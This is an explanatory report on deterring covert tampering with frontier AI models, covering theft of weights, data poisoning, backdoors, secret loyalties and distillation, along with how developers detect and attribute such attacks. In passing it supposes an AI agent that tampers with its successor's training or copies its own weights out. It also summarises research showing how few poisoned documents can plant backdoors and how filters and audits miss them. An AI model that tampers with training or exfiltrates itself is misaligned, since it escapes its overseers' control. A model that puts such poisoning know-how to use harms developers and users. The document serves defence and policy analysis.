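# Deterring covert tampering with frontier AI models when the culprit cannot be proven

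## What is covert tampering with an AI model, and what would it mean to deter it?

Covert tampering with an AI model means secretly stealing it, altering it, or manipulating the data it learns from. Governments worry most about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. These models write software, analyse intelligence and help with scientific research. A rival state therefore has reason to want a copy of one, and to want a competitor's model to work badly or serve someone else's interests.

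States usually discourage hostile acts by threatening to punish the offender, which requires knowing who the offender is. Someone who copies a file or plants documents on the public web may leave no evidence of their identity, and the victim may never learn that it happened. How much this matters depends on the kind of tampering, and the kinds are easiest to tell apart by the stage of a model's development at which they occur.

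### How developers build a model, and where attackers get in

A frontier model is a neural network, a very large web of simple calculating units joined by connections whose strengths are recorded as numbers called weights. Training sets the weights by running examples through the network and adjusting the connections when the output is wrong. Once training ends, the weights are, for practical purposes, the model, and anyone who has them can run and modify it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying the finished file costs almost nothing.

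Developers begin by collecting and cleaning data. Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, says it trained its 2026 model Claude Fable 5.1 on public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, meaning material that other models generated. In pre-training, the network then learns from this data for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

An outsider can interfere at this point without access to the developer's computers, by placing material in training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. This is called data poisoning. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as "Pliny the Liberator", working alone, put malicious text into public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used in training its R1 model. Users could then get past the model's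 safety restrictions. The attacker has little control over the result, because the developer may filter the text out or never select it, and text that gets through may not have the intended effect.

Next, in post-training, developers refine the model with smaller, more selective sets of examples and with feedback that rewards good answers. Most of this data is private, so poisoning it usually takes an insider or a break-in, although an outsider can manipulate the "thumbs up" ratings that some developers feed back into training. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that developers vet post-training data less strictly than web data. An insider can also study the filters and write poisoned examples that pass them.

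The weights are then stored as files on the developer's servers, where a thief can copy them. An intruder can also alter them directly, by setting some to zero or adding random noise, or replace the whole file with a version trained elsewhere. Direct edits tend to show up when developers compare the file with saved earlier copies, so Banerjee and Aarne worry more about replacement. One safeguard is attestation, a signed statement from hardware or software about what it is running, which others can check. Finally, the developer deploys the model by building it into a product and giving customers access. With most leading commercial models, customers send questions and receive answers but never get the weights. Later updates often involve more training, which creates the earlier opportunities for tampering again.

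### Theft, sabotage and subversion

Information security has long distinguished confidentiality, which means keeping information secret, from integrity, which means keeping data and systems free of unauthorised changes. Stealing a model's weights breaches confidentiality. The theft can go unnoticed partly because the developer's own model works as before. Sabotage and subversion breach integrity because they leave the developer with a different model from the one it meant to build.

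Banerjee's blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?*, which its author calls hastily written, begins by discounting two obvious reasons for stealing a model that anyone can rent. A thief would struggle to make money by selling public access, because the original developer has more computing capacity and can charge less. Weights alone also reveal little of the know-how that went into training.

Other motives for theft are more plausible. A thief can strip out the safety training and use the model for mass surveillance or weapons development. An unreleased model would be valuable to steal if it speeds up AI research, because a lagging country could run the copy and catch up. Another government might pay more than $100 million for the weights, though Banerjee doubts they are worth that much if freely downloadable models trail the frontier by only a couple of months. Activists might steal the weights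 to publish them on principle.

Model sabotage is tampering that makes a model less capable, reliable or efficient in order to hold a competitor back. Banerjee and Aarne see Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, as the precedent. They expect states to put that kind of effort into sabotaging AI once AI becomes central to weapons and weapons development, but think such effort is unlikely before then.

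Model subversion is tampering that makes a model serve the attacker, either always or under conditions the attacker chooses. A crude form gives the model a political slant, which testers can find by asking enough political questions. A backdoor is harder to find because the hidden behaviour appears only when a particular trigger is present. For example, an autonomous drone might perform normally in every test but fail to engage any target with a certain visual marking. An attacker may not need many malicious documents to plant a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 were enough for models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, though all of these models are far smaller than a frontier model.

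The most ambitious form of tampering gives a model a secret loyalty, so that it works out for itself how to advance the attacker's interests across many situations, without needing a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne regard this as the gravest long-term threat. Subversion is attractive because it can reach many targets at once. A subverted coding model could plant weaknesses in the software of everyone who uses it, whereas a spy who breaks into a company compromises only that company.

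### The disputed case of distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, with or without permission. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling someone else's model. To do that, the distiller opens accounts, asks a great many questions and trains a new model on the answers. The new model gains some of the original's capability, but the original's weights never leave the developer's servers and the original model does not change.

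*Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues on those grounds that "theft" is the wrong word. Answers that any account holder can get are hard to describe as trade secrets, and copyright does not cover text without a human author. Breaking a company's terms of service is not generally a crime either. Distillers who use false identities, or who regain access after the developer cuts them off, may well violate US computer-fraud law, but through the evasion rather than the distillation itself. *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, a commentary by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, sets out a contrary theory that the secret is the model's learned abilities, which the owner made available only through controlled access, and that mass extraction takes what the owner held back.

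US officials, who accuse Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, lean towards the harsher view. Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, finds this inconsistent, since the same government defends American developers' training on other people's writing as fair use. The disagreement is about whether the wrong lies in how someone obtained a capability or in their having it at all. Deterring distillation requires settling that first, because a threat of punishment is weak when nobody agrees which rule the offender broke.

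### Who might do it

Banerjee and Aarne think states are the actors most likely to attack a model's integrity. States have money, patience, knowledge of unpublished software flaws, and intelligence services that can recruit a developer's employees. The main deterrent is the risk of exposure, which might lead to diplomatic damage and retaliation.

Some insiders work for a foreign intelligence service, so they overlap with states, while others act from conviction or a grudge. Insiders already have access and know where monitoring is weak. Prosecution is a serious threat to them, although Banerjee and Aarne know of no case that tests whether US computer-fraud law covers an employee who subverts a model through access the employer granted. Banerjee and Aarne also single out executives, who can override security controls and might want a model loyal to themselves.

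Criminals want money, and stealing weights or holding data to ransom pays better than subversion. A gang could in principle slant a model that investment funds rely on and bet on the result, but this is hard and the payoff is uncertain. Terrorist groups have political aims and small budgets, so they are more likely to try crude poisoning of public data.

An AI agent acting without anyone's instructions is unlike the other possible culprits. Training can leave a model with goals its developers did not intend. Since developers use models to help build their successors, such an agent might tamper with the next model's training or copy its own weights to an outside machine. There is no obvious way for sanctions or prison sentences to deter it. The victim might also mistake its actions for those of a foreign intelligence service.

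### What deterrence requires

In *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace*, the political scientist Joseph Nye (2017) defines deterrence as making people believe they will lose more from an act than they expect to gain. He cautions against reasoning from nuclear weapons, because nuclear deterrence aims at total prevention and no state expects to prevent every cyberattack. Much behavior in computer networks is closer to crime, which governments keep trying to deter even though they cannot prevent all of it.

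Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it unlikely to succeed or by making it take too much effort or money. Hardened servers and good data filters both do this. RAND, a US research organisation, grades the protection of model weights on a scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, based on how strong an attacker each level should stop. Denial has a large advantage here because it works even when nobody can identify the attacker. However, The Strategist's *Deterrence in cyberspace* gives it a larger role against non-state attackers than against major states with capable intelligence services.

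Deterrence by punishment discourages an act by threatening to impose a cost afterwards. It needs four things, in this order:

1. The victim notices the act. When an attack happens and the victim does not notice, that is a detection failure.
2. The victim names the culprit. Attribution is the judgement of who carried out or ordered an act, held with some degree of confidence.
3. The response is credible, meaning that the victim is able and willing to carry it out. Options include indictments, sanctions and countermeasures. In international law, a countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that is permitted in response to another state's unlawful act.
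4. The culprit expects all this beforehand. Governments try to create that expectation through declaratory policy, which is what they say in advance about how they will respond.

The chances of detection, attribution and response multiply, so moderate doubt about each one makes the threat of punishment weak. Suppose an attacker sees a 50 percent chance that the victim notices the tampering, a 60 percent chance that the victim then names the right culprit, and a 50 percent chance that a response follows. The chance of punishment is then 15 percent. If the attacker is sure of the gain, the penalty would have to be nearly seven times the gain to make the attack a bad bet.

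But these are the attacker's estimates, and they may be wrong. As Nye points out, an attacking government knows what it did but not how good the other side's forensics and intelligence are. It also can't be sure that anyone believes its denials. A threat can therefore deter even when the victim's evidence would be poor, and can fail when the evidence would be excellent if the attacker doesn't know that.

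The weakest link varies with the kind of tampering. Suppose a foreign service breaks into a developer's network and copies the weights of an unreleased model. If anyone notices the theft, the weak point is the fourth link, the culprit's expectation. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US government generally succeeds in tracing major cyber operations to their source, but that it had made no clear commitment about how it would respond to an attack on a private company's AI models, so a thief could reasonably judge the risk acceptable.

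Suppose someone plants text on the web that makes the next model worse at programming. Routine tests would probably show the drop. The hardest part of punishing this sabotage would be naming the culprit, because training runs also go wrong for innocent reasons and anyone could have posted the text.

With subversion, the first link, detecting the act, is already difficult. Banerjee and Aarne imagine Chinese operatives in 2028 poisoning a coding model so that it writes exploitable bugs only when it detects signs of American software. The operatives keep the bugs rare enough to pass for ordinary mistakes, and the developer doesn't find out for nine months. With distillation, account records may reveal both the act and the culprit, but the third link is in doubt because the legal ground for a response is uncertain.

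### Three meanings of "cannot be proven"

When people say that nobody can prove who tampered with a model, they may mean any of three situations. In the most familiar one, the victim knows that an attack happened but not who did it. A victim who rushes to name a culprit may blame the wrong party, an error called misidentification. When someone stole 76 million addresses from the bank JPMorgan Chase, many observers blamed Russia, but Nye recounts that by 2015 the US Justice Department had identified a criminal gang led by two Israelis and an American. Attackers can invite this error with a false flag, an operation made to look like someone else's work. A false alarm is a bigger mistake, because the victim perceives an attack when there was none. Better forensics and more time help with all of these problems, but waiting can weaken the response. The Strategist describes punishment as "slowed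 and blunted" when the victim cannot readily identify the attacker.

In other cases the victim knows who did it but cannot show it publicly. After the 2014 attack on the film company Sony Pictures, the US government blamed North Korea but at first avoided explaining fully how it knew. Many technical experts were sceptical. Their doubts eased after a press leak suggested that the United States had access to North Korean networks, but the leak also exposed a sensitive intelligence source. Nye concludes that attribution has several audiences. A government deciding whether to retaliate wants high confidence and can draw on spies and intercepts, whereas the public at home and abroad wants evidence it can see. Gekker and colleagues find the same gap between what a government knows and what it can show in cases of AI theft, and note that it gives the culprit some deniability. More forensic work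 may do little to close this gap. The government has to decide how much to reveal, and whether to act on evidence it will not publish.

Last, the victim may not know that anything happened. A backdoor may lie dormant in a model that passes every test, or a copy of the weights may be running on a foreign server while the original works normally. Better attribution would not help a government here, because it has no suspect and no evidence to weigh. Denial still works, because a filter can remove poisoned text whether or not anyone realises that it was an attack. Punishment has to wait for discovery, but the threat of it may still deter, since an attacker who plants a backdoor today risks someone finding it months or years later and trying to work out who put it there.

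## Would a developer notice that a model had been stolen or altered?

A developer's chance of noticing covert tampering depends largely on whether it has something trustworthy to compare the model with. If someone changes a finished file of weights, the developer can check the file against an earlier record and find the change within minutes. If someone poisons the data before training, no clean version of the model ever exists, so the developer has to look for faults without knowing exactly how the model should behave. Theft doesn't change the model, so evidence of it has to come from the computers and networks around the model.

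### Theft

To copy the weights, a thief has to read them from storage and move them out, and both steps can show up in logs. For example, the logs may show an account opening the weights for the first time. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which takes a little over two hours to send at one gigabit per second. A surge of that size to an unfamiliar address is easy to spot if somebody is watching. But a thief who sends only 10 gigabytes a day can still finish in 100 days, and that rate may pass for ordinary business traffic. An insider who walks out with the weights on a storage drive creates no outgoing traffic.

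Engineers back up weights, move them between data centres and load them onto new machines, and this looks much like theft in the logs. The more sensitive the developer makes its alarms, the more often routine work will set them off.

A developer that misses the copying may still detect the theft when the copy surfaces. If the thief publishes the weights or sells access to them, the developer can compare the copy with its own model, and watermarks may help link the two. Activists would reveal the theft themselves by publishing the weights, but an intelligence service that runs the copy on a closed network may never reveal it. Nobody knows how often thefts go undetected, because statistics include only the thefts that someone notices.

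### Altered or swapped weights

Changes to a finished model are the easiest tampering to detect, thanks to the cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 256 bits. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single weight gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same string. A developer can use hashes like this:

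1. Whenever it saves a checkpoint, which is a snapshot of the weights at one moment in training, the developer computes the hash.
2. It signs the hash with a private key, a secret number kept on a separate, well-guarded machine. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm the signature, but only the holder of the private key can make one.
3. Before loading the weights onto the servers that answer customers, and at intervals afterwards, a program recomputes the hash from the file in use.
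4. If the result differs from the signed hash, the file has changed.

The signature matters because an intruder who can replace the weights can often replace an unsigned list of hashes too. Banerjee and Aarne recommend signed checkpoints as the main defence against swapped models. They also want several people to approve each deployment, which makes it harder for one insider to get a bad model through. Hash checks also flag innocent changes, such as a disk error or a compressed version that an engineer forgot to sign. The developer can usually clear up these false alarms by finding out who made the new file.

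A matching hash shows only that the file is the one somebody signed. If the model was poisoned before it was signed, the hash will still match. Hashes help less during training, because the weights change at every step and there is no fixed file to compare them with. Banerjee and Aarne suggest recording the weights, the data and the random numbers used at each step, but expect this to require an impractical amount of storage. An auditor could instead repeat part of the training and check that it produces the same weights. But training does not currently repeat exactly, so the weights could differ even if nobody tampered with them.

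Crude damage also shows up in the log developers keep of the model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Loss normally falls fairly smoothly during training. If an intruder adds random noise to the weights, the loss jumps, and the log shows between which two checkpoints the jump occurred. Setting many weights to zero is even easier to detect, because a program can count the zeros. However, loss is an average over a great deal of text, so damage to one narrow skill might hardly change it. A faulty chip or a bad batch of data can also make the loss jump.

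### Stuxnet and the problem of bad luck

A victim may see the damage without realising that anyone caused it. The clearest precedent is the Stuxnet worm, which infected the controllers of the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium at Natanz. At long intervals, it briefly changed the centrifuges' speed, straining the rotors, while showing operators recordings of normal readings.

Centrifuges of this type often broke down anyway. David Sanger of the New York Times reported in 2012 that the planners had counted on this and expected the Iranians to blame bad parts, bad engineering or incompetence. By Sanger's account, the Iranians shut down whole groups of machines to look for the fault and dismissed staff. International inspectors saw workers removing unusually many centrifuges around the start of 2010 but did not know why. That June, a small security company in Belarus discovered the malware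 while examining a customer's computers in Iran that kept restarting. The failures had begun around 2008, so the operation had gone unrecognised for about two years.

An attacker could aim for the same confusion in AI by making training runs fail slightly more often than usual or a model turn out slightly worse than planned. The developer would have an easier time investigating than the engineers at Natanz, because it can retest saved checkpoints on a separate machine. But training also has many ordinary faults, and the developer could mistake sabotage for one of them. It also couldn't trust a loss curve if the intruder could rewrite the log, just as the operators at Natanz couldn't trust their screens once the worm controlled them.

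### How much poison it takes

Hashes work on datasets too. A developer that hashes its data on arrival can tell whether an insider later added anything, but not whether the text was already poisoned when it arrived. The developer's chance of finding that poison depends partly on how much of it the attacker needs.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size they tested, but 100 were not. They trained 72 models from scratch, the largest with 13 billion weights, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of their training data. Researchers had assumed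 that an attacker needed to control some fixed share of the data, which would protect large models because they train on so much text.

The experiment differs greatly from an attack on a frontier model. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the researchers chose it because they could measure it before post-training. They also put the poison directly into the training data, where no filter could remove it. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training. A second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, slowly weakened as the model trained on more clean text.

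*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a backdoor planted during pretraining survives clean post-training. The researchers trained models with up to 4 billion weights on data that was 0.1 percent poisoned, then used clean post-training to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. When the trigger was ordinary text that a victim's own requests would contain, the largest model issued the attacker's command in at least one of 32 attempts for 92.7 percent of test requests. The figure was 10.5 percent when the trigger was a rare string that the attacker had to place in text the agent would read.

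So a backdoor can survive clean post-training, but this attack used roughly half a million documents. At 2,500 documents, in a single run with the rare string, the figure was 1.4 percent. The 250-document result is therefore weak evidence that someone could take control of a finished agent with so few documents. But the attack grew stronger with each increase in model size, and nobody has published a comparable test on a frontier training run.

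Ordinary quality tests would not have revealed the poisoning. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 percent on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3 percent for the clean one, and the poisoned models almost never issued the command without the trigger.

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) studied how a model's size affects how quickly it learns harmful behaviour during fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on a small set of examples. They fine-tuned 24 downloadable models, with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, on sets of 5,000 examples of which at most 2 percent were harmful. Larger models generally learned the harmful behaviour faster, although Google's Gemma 2 models seemed to show the opposite trend. The evidence on size was inconclusive for a backdoor that put security flaws into code when the prompt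 gave a certain year. The study did not test whether a developer's later training would undo the poisoning.

Bowen and colleagues also found that OpenAI's automated checks blocked versions of GPT-4o fine-tuned on harmful answers but let through a version that had learned a strong political slant.

An attacker who uses too many poisoned examples can make a backdoor easier to discover. In *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors in tool-using agents, attacks again succeeded more often as the number of poisoned examples rose. But once these outnumbered the benign examples, the hidden behaviour no longer depended on its trigger, so ordinary use could reveal it.

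### Why filters miss it

A filter has to be extremely accurate to stop an attack that needs so few documents. If a filter removes 99.9 percent of poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 to get through has to supply 250,000. Banerjee and Aarne work through a similar case for a hypothetical model with 5 trillion weights, trained on 100 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read). They find that the attacker would need about 287 million poisoned tokens, or 0.00029 percent of the total. Their calculation assumes that 250 documents would still be enough for a model nearly 400 times larger than any that Souly and colleagues trained.

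Filters also remove clean text. If this one wrongly discarded 1 percent of the clean data, it would throw away a trillion tokens, and only about 3 in 10,000 discarded tokens would be poison. Staff who look through the discards could therefore see no sign of an attack even if the filter were removing nearly all of the attacker's material. Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting known malicious samples to check that the filters still work. This would expose a sabotaged filter, but not poison that the filter could never recognise.

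Some poisoned training data may be almost impossible to recognise one example at a time. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on short, ordinary answers to everyday questions. The answers came from a model with a hidden preference, such as one for the United Kingdom or Catholicism, and the researchers had removed any that visibly referred to it. The trained models picked up the preference anyway. None of the main filters caught more than 6 percent of the poisoned examples, about the rate at which they flagged clean ones. Even giving the filter an exact description of the attack made little difference. GPT-4.1 named Catholicism as its favourite in 66 percent of tests when trained on the data left by that filter, compared with 64 percent when the researchers instead deleted a tenth of the examples at random.

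These experiments tested the filters under conditions that favored the attacker. In the main experiments, every training example was poisoned. The attack's success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, whereas in Souly and colleagues' work it depended on the number, so a few hundred such examples in a large dataset would probably achieve little. Draganov and colleagues also planted opinions rather than changing a model's skills, and did not test whether human reviewers would notice anything.

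As Banerjee and Aarne summarise Betley and colleagues' *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), a model can learn both a trigger and the associated bad behaviour by generalising from related examples, without either appearing in its training data. A search of the data for suspicious phrases would therefore find nothing, and Banerjee and Aarne knew of no technique for detecting such backdoors. Draganov and colleagues report that a language model given a description of what to look for flagged every poisoned example in two of Betley and colleagues' datasets, but a real defender would not have that description. The backdoors were also produced by narrow fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether the effect would survive if the examples were mixed with trillions of tokens of other text.

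Banerjee and Aarne's source for the reported poisoning of DeepSeek's R1 model through code repositories is an account that Pliny the Liberator co-wrote. Because Pliny disclosed the poisoning, the case did not test whether anyone could detect secret tampering. It also does not show how often such attempts fail, or how long DeepSeek would have taken to notice without the disclosure.

### Testing a finished model's behaviour

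If poisoned data gets past the filters, the developer can still look for its effects in the finished model. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models with backdoors, such as writing safe code in one year and vulnerable code in the next, and found that standard safety training did not remove them. Most work since then has tried to detect backdoors.

The simplest approach is to question the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, including secret loyalties to a country, and trained them not to confess. An automated investigator then questioned each model and made up to ten guesses about what it was hiding. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5 percent of attempts. The best additional tool raised this to 58 percent by having another model write many varied openings for the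 suspect model to continue. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and today's best models might do better. But the investigator knew there was something to find, so the benchmark could not measure false alarms.

Other studies have measured false alarms and found that they can be very common. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an auditor read a model's answers without knowing whether it had a hidden goal. When the prompt forbade the model to deny having goals, the auditor cleared an unmodified Llama model in only 8 percent of trials and usually reported a vague aim instead, such as keeping users engaged. Under two other prompts, it cleared the model about half the time. In audits by Draganov and colleagues, direct questions led a judge to find something odd in every test of the simple poisoned models, but also in 30 percent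 of tests of the clean one. The same questions worked much less well when the planted preference depended on a trigger.

A developer can also run the model repeatedly, hoping to find the trigger by chance. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested this on six backdoored models by feeding each model's output back to it as the next input. About 2.2 percent of tries found a trigger, while about 0.2 percent of tries on clean models gave a false alarm. Each try takes little compute, so a low hit rate need not be a problem. But the rate varied from 7 percent on one model to zero on another, so finding nothing after hundreds of tries does not show that a model is clean.

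### Examining the weights

A developer can also use its access to the model's weights to search for backdoors. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to plant the backdoor, and the right prompt can make them repeat fragments of those examples. The scanner collects these fragments, picks out suspicious strings and tests each one as a possible trigger. A real trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes the output unusually predictable. The scanner does not have to find the exact trigger, because part of it often activates the backdoor.

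*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. That is a good result, but 13 models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flags one in five clean models would still clear all 13 about one time in 18.

The tests covered models of up to 14 billion weights, and Microsoft says the method works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. It may miss subtler backdoors. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether backdoored models leak their training examples, using a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional series. Only 1 of 512 freely generated outputs was related to the backdoor.

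*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing et al., 2026) tested several methods of searching for triggers on about 800 backdoored models with up to 70 billion weights. The best method tried about 24,000 candidate words and ranked them by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. But the researchers had included the trigger among the candidates, and they knew which bad behaviour to look for. In one model, 97 percent of random words had the same effect as the trigger, so the ranking could not identify it. Measuring how the weights responded to each word removed most of these false leads. This kind of search could not find triggers that were a topic of conversation rather than a particular word.

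Developers can also compare the weights before and after fine-tuning, since they normally keep both versions. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) did this with small models and at first wrongly flagged 2 of 6 clean ones because they had trained at a slower rate than the others. After a correction, the method flagged none of the clean models and still caught every backdoored one in that run. So a legitimate change in training settings can look like tampering unless the method corrects for it. The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) identified all three backdoored models in a small test but also flagged all five clean ones.

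### A blind exercise

In most of these studies, the researchers planted the backdoor themselves and then measured whether a method could find it. A blind exercise comes closer to a developer's real position. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) reports one that the UK AI Security Institute ran with outside researchers. One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The rest performed at their true ability but had odd habits meant to mislead investigators, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had to work out which models were underperforming.

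In a first phase that allowed 160 person-hours of work, the investigators classified one of five models correctly. They missed a model that was underperforming and accused all three honest ones. In a second phase, when they could also train the models, they classified two of the five correctly. Five models and one team are too few to estimate an error rate, but the exercise is directly relevant to model sabotage because a saboteur could plant the same kind of conditional underperformance. The false accusations suggest that people looking for sabotage can find convincing evidence of it in models that were never sabotaged.

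The exercise also pointed to a remedy, since training a model on a single correct answer from the test restored the full performance of every model that had been holding back. This sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back. A developer that mainly wants its model to work could use such training without finding out whether anyone had tampered with the model.

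### Catching the behaviour in use

Some methods detect a backdoor when it activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes detectors that read a sleeper-agent model's internal activity and tell almost perfectly whether it is about to misbehave, even when the detectors' training examples did not include the trigger. These detectors may not work on other kinds of models, or on a backdoor designed to evade them. Hu and colleagues favour checking an agent's commands before they run, because a backdoored agent has to issue a harmful command at some point, whatever the trigger was. This works better for conspicuous actions than for subtle ones. For example, a command filter would not recognise an exploitable bug that a subverted coding model occasionally writes.

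A positive result from any of these methods could easily be a false alarm, because real backdoors are presumably rare. Suppose 1 model in 100 has one, and a scanner catches 88 percent of them while wrongly flagging 5 percent of clean models. A flagged model would have only about a 15 percent chance of being backdoored. The developer would have good reason to investigate, but weak grounds for telling a government that someone had tampered with the model.

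The table gives estimates for a well-run developer using current methods. Entries marked J are judgements, and the others follow from how a method works or from the tests and cases above.

| Kind of tampering | Likelihood of notice | Time to notice | Main false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Moderate for a fast copy over the network, low for a slow one or an insider with a drive (J) | Hours if an alarm works; otherwise when the copy surfaces, possibly never (J) | Routine backups and transfers (J) |
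| Altered or swapped weights | Nearly certain for a finished model if the developer checks signed hashes and keeps the key safe; lower during training (J) | The next hash check | A legitimate new version that nobody signed (J) |
| Poisoned data | High for a broad loss of ability, though perhaps not recognised as an attack; low for a backdoor with an unknown trigger (J) | Days or weeks for a broad loss of ability; months or years for a backdoor, possibly never (J) | A clean model that looks suspicious, as with all five in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* and all three honest models in Taylor and colleagues' first phase |

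## How would investigators work out who did it?

Investigators gather many weak clues, such as reused code, rented servers and intercepted phone calls, to reach some degree of confidence in one suspect, because they seldom find a single piece of evidence that identifies the culprit. Governments have investigated computer break-ins this way since the late 1990s. Much of their experience applies to AI, because an outsider who steals a model or swaps its weights usually has to break into a network first. That experience is much less useful when someone poisons public data, since there is no break-in to investigate.

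### From log files to a culprit

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) divides the work into three layers. On the technical layer, analysts establish how the intruder got in and what happened next. On the operational layer, they work out what kind of operation it was and what sort of attacker could have mounted it. On the strategic layer, officials judge who was responsible and why. Confidence usually falls from one layer to the next, because analysts can tell from a log file how someone entered a network but rarely what they wanted there.

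Technical evidence includes malicious programs, internet addresses, the servers an attacker used and the hours the attacker worked. Attackers reuse code and servers to save effort, which lets investigators link one operation to another. The spying program Duqu shared key modules with Stuxnet, and because that code was not widely available, researchers were fairly sure that the same people wrote both. When the United States indicted five Chinese officers for hacking in 2014, prosecutors noted that the group's software checked for instructions during Shanghai business hours, with breaks at lunch, at night and on weekends. The typical mistake with technical evidence is to trust a clue that anyone could fake. Rid and Buchanan warn that working hours and language settings are both easy to forge, and that some hacking tools are so common that finding one does little to identify the attacker.

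On the operational layer, analysts ask what the attacker must have known and had beforehand. The makers of Stuxnet needed detailed knowledge of Iran's centrifuges and probably some centrifuges to practise on, which ruled out nearly everyone except a few governments. Similarly, if a swapped model passed all of a developer's private tests, whoever made it probably knew the tests, so investigators would look closely at employees and earlier break-ins. A common mistake is to study one incident without seeing the larger operation. In 2011, intruders broke into the security company RSA, whose login system many businesses used, and reportedly used what they took to enter the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. An investigator who looked only at RSA would have misjudged the intruders' goal.

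Investigators base strategic judgements partly on the damage, which can mislead them because attackers do not always cause the damage they intend. A small power cut could be a warning, a failed attempt to cause a bigger one, or an accident by a spy who was only looking around. Prejudice can also mislead investigators. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators who trace an attack to local Shia activists and then assume, without enough evidence, that Iran gave the orders. An American AI developer that has spent years preparing for Chinese espionage might be just as quick to blame Beijing for the work of a disgruntled employee.

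Investigators mostly get better answers on the operational and strategic layers from sources outside the victim's network. In 1998, US officials discovered that someone had been taking files from the Defense Department, NASA and several universities, in a case they called Moonlight Maze. The digital evidence was not enough to identify the intruders, so a military team added intercepted communications, human sources and old overhead photographs of suspect buildings, to see whether anyone had recently installed communications equipment. The team then attributed the break-ins to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. A private company can sometimes trace an intruder using public material. A researcher at the security company CrowdStrike followed the online nickname "cpyy" to a man's photo albums, and from details in the photos to a Chinese military headquarters in Shanghai. But Rid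 and Buchanan conclude that only states have enough sources to trace the most sophisticated operations with high confidence. An AI developer would therefore probably need an intelligence service's help to find out who ordered a theft.

Investigators may identify the organisation behind an attack without learning who ordered it. In *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) separate the questions of whose system carried out an attack, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment. They rate the technical evidence on Stuxnet as strong, yet no public record shows which unit or commander authorised it. They rate the technical evidence as weak for Volt Typhoon, a campaign inside American infrastructure that the US government attributes to China, because the intruders used tools already on the victims' machines rather than distinctive ones of their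 own. A thief who copies weights with the developer's own backup software would also leave investigators little to compare with other attacks.

### Large operations and small ones

Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, argued in *Tipping the Scales* (2015) that larger attacks are easier to attribute. A complex operation against a valuable target takes many people and long preparation, so the attackers have more chances to make a mistake or be overheard. The victim also has more reason to pay for a thorough investigation. Minor attacks take few resources and are often not worth investigating, so anonymity protects small offenders better than large ones.

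By this argument, stealing the weights of a leading unreleased model should be one of the easier kinds of tampering to trace, provided that someone notices it, because the thief has to get past serious defences and the victim's government would care a great deal. Lindsay's link between effort and harm does not hold for planting a few hundred documents on the web, which is a small operation that could do large damage.

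The record partly supports his argument. Egloff observes in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* that states have become better at attribution and that, contrary to common belief, much of the significant activity has been attributed. But a big operation can still go unsolved. In the 2015 WikiSaudiLeaks case, documents were stolen and leaked as part of what *Attributing digital covert action* (2024) describes as a larger campaign of hacking, deception and disinformation. More than eight years later, nobody had established who was behind it.

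### How much one clue is worth

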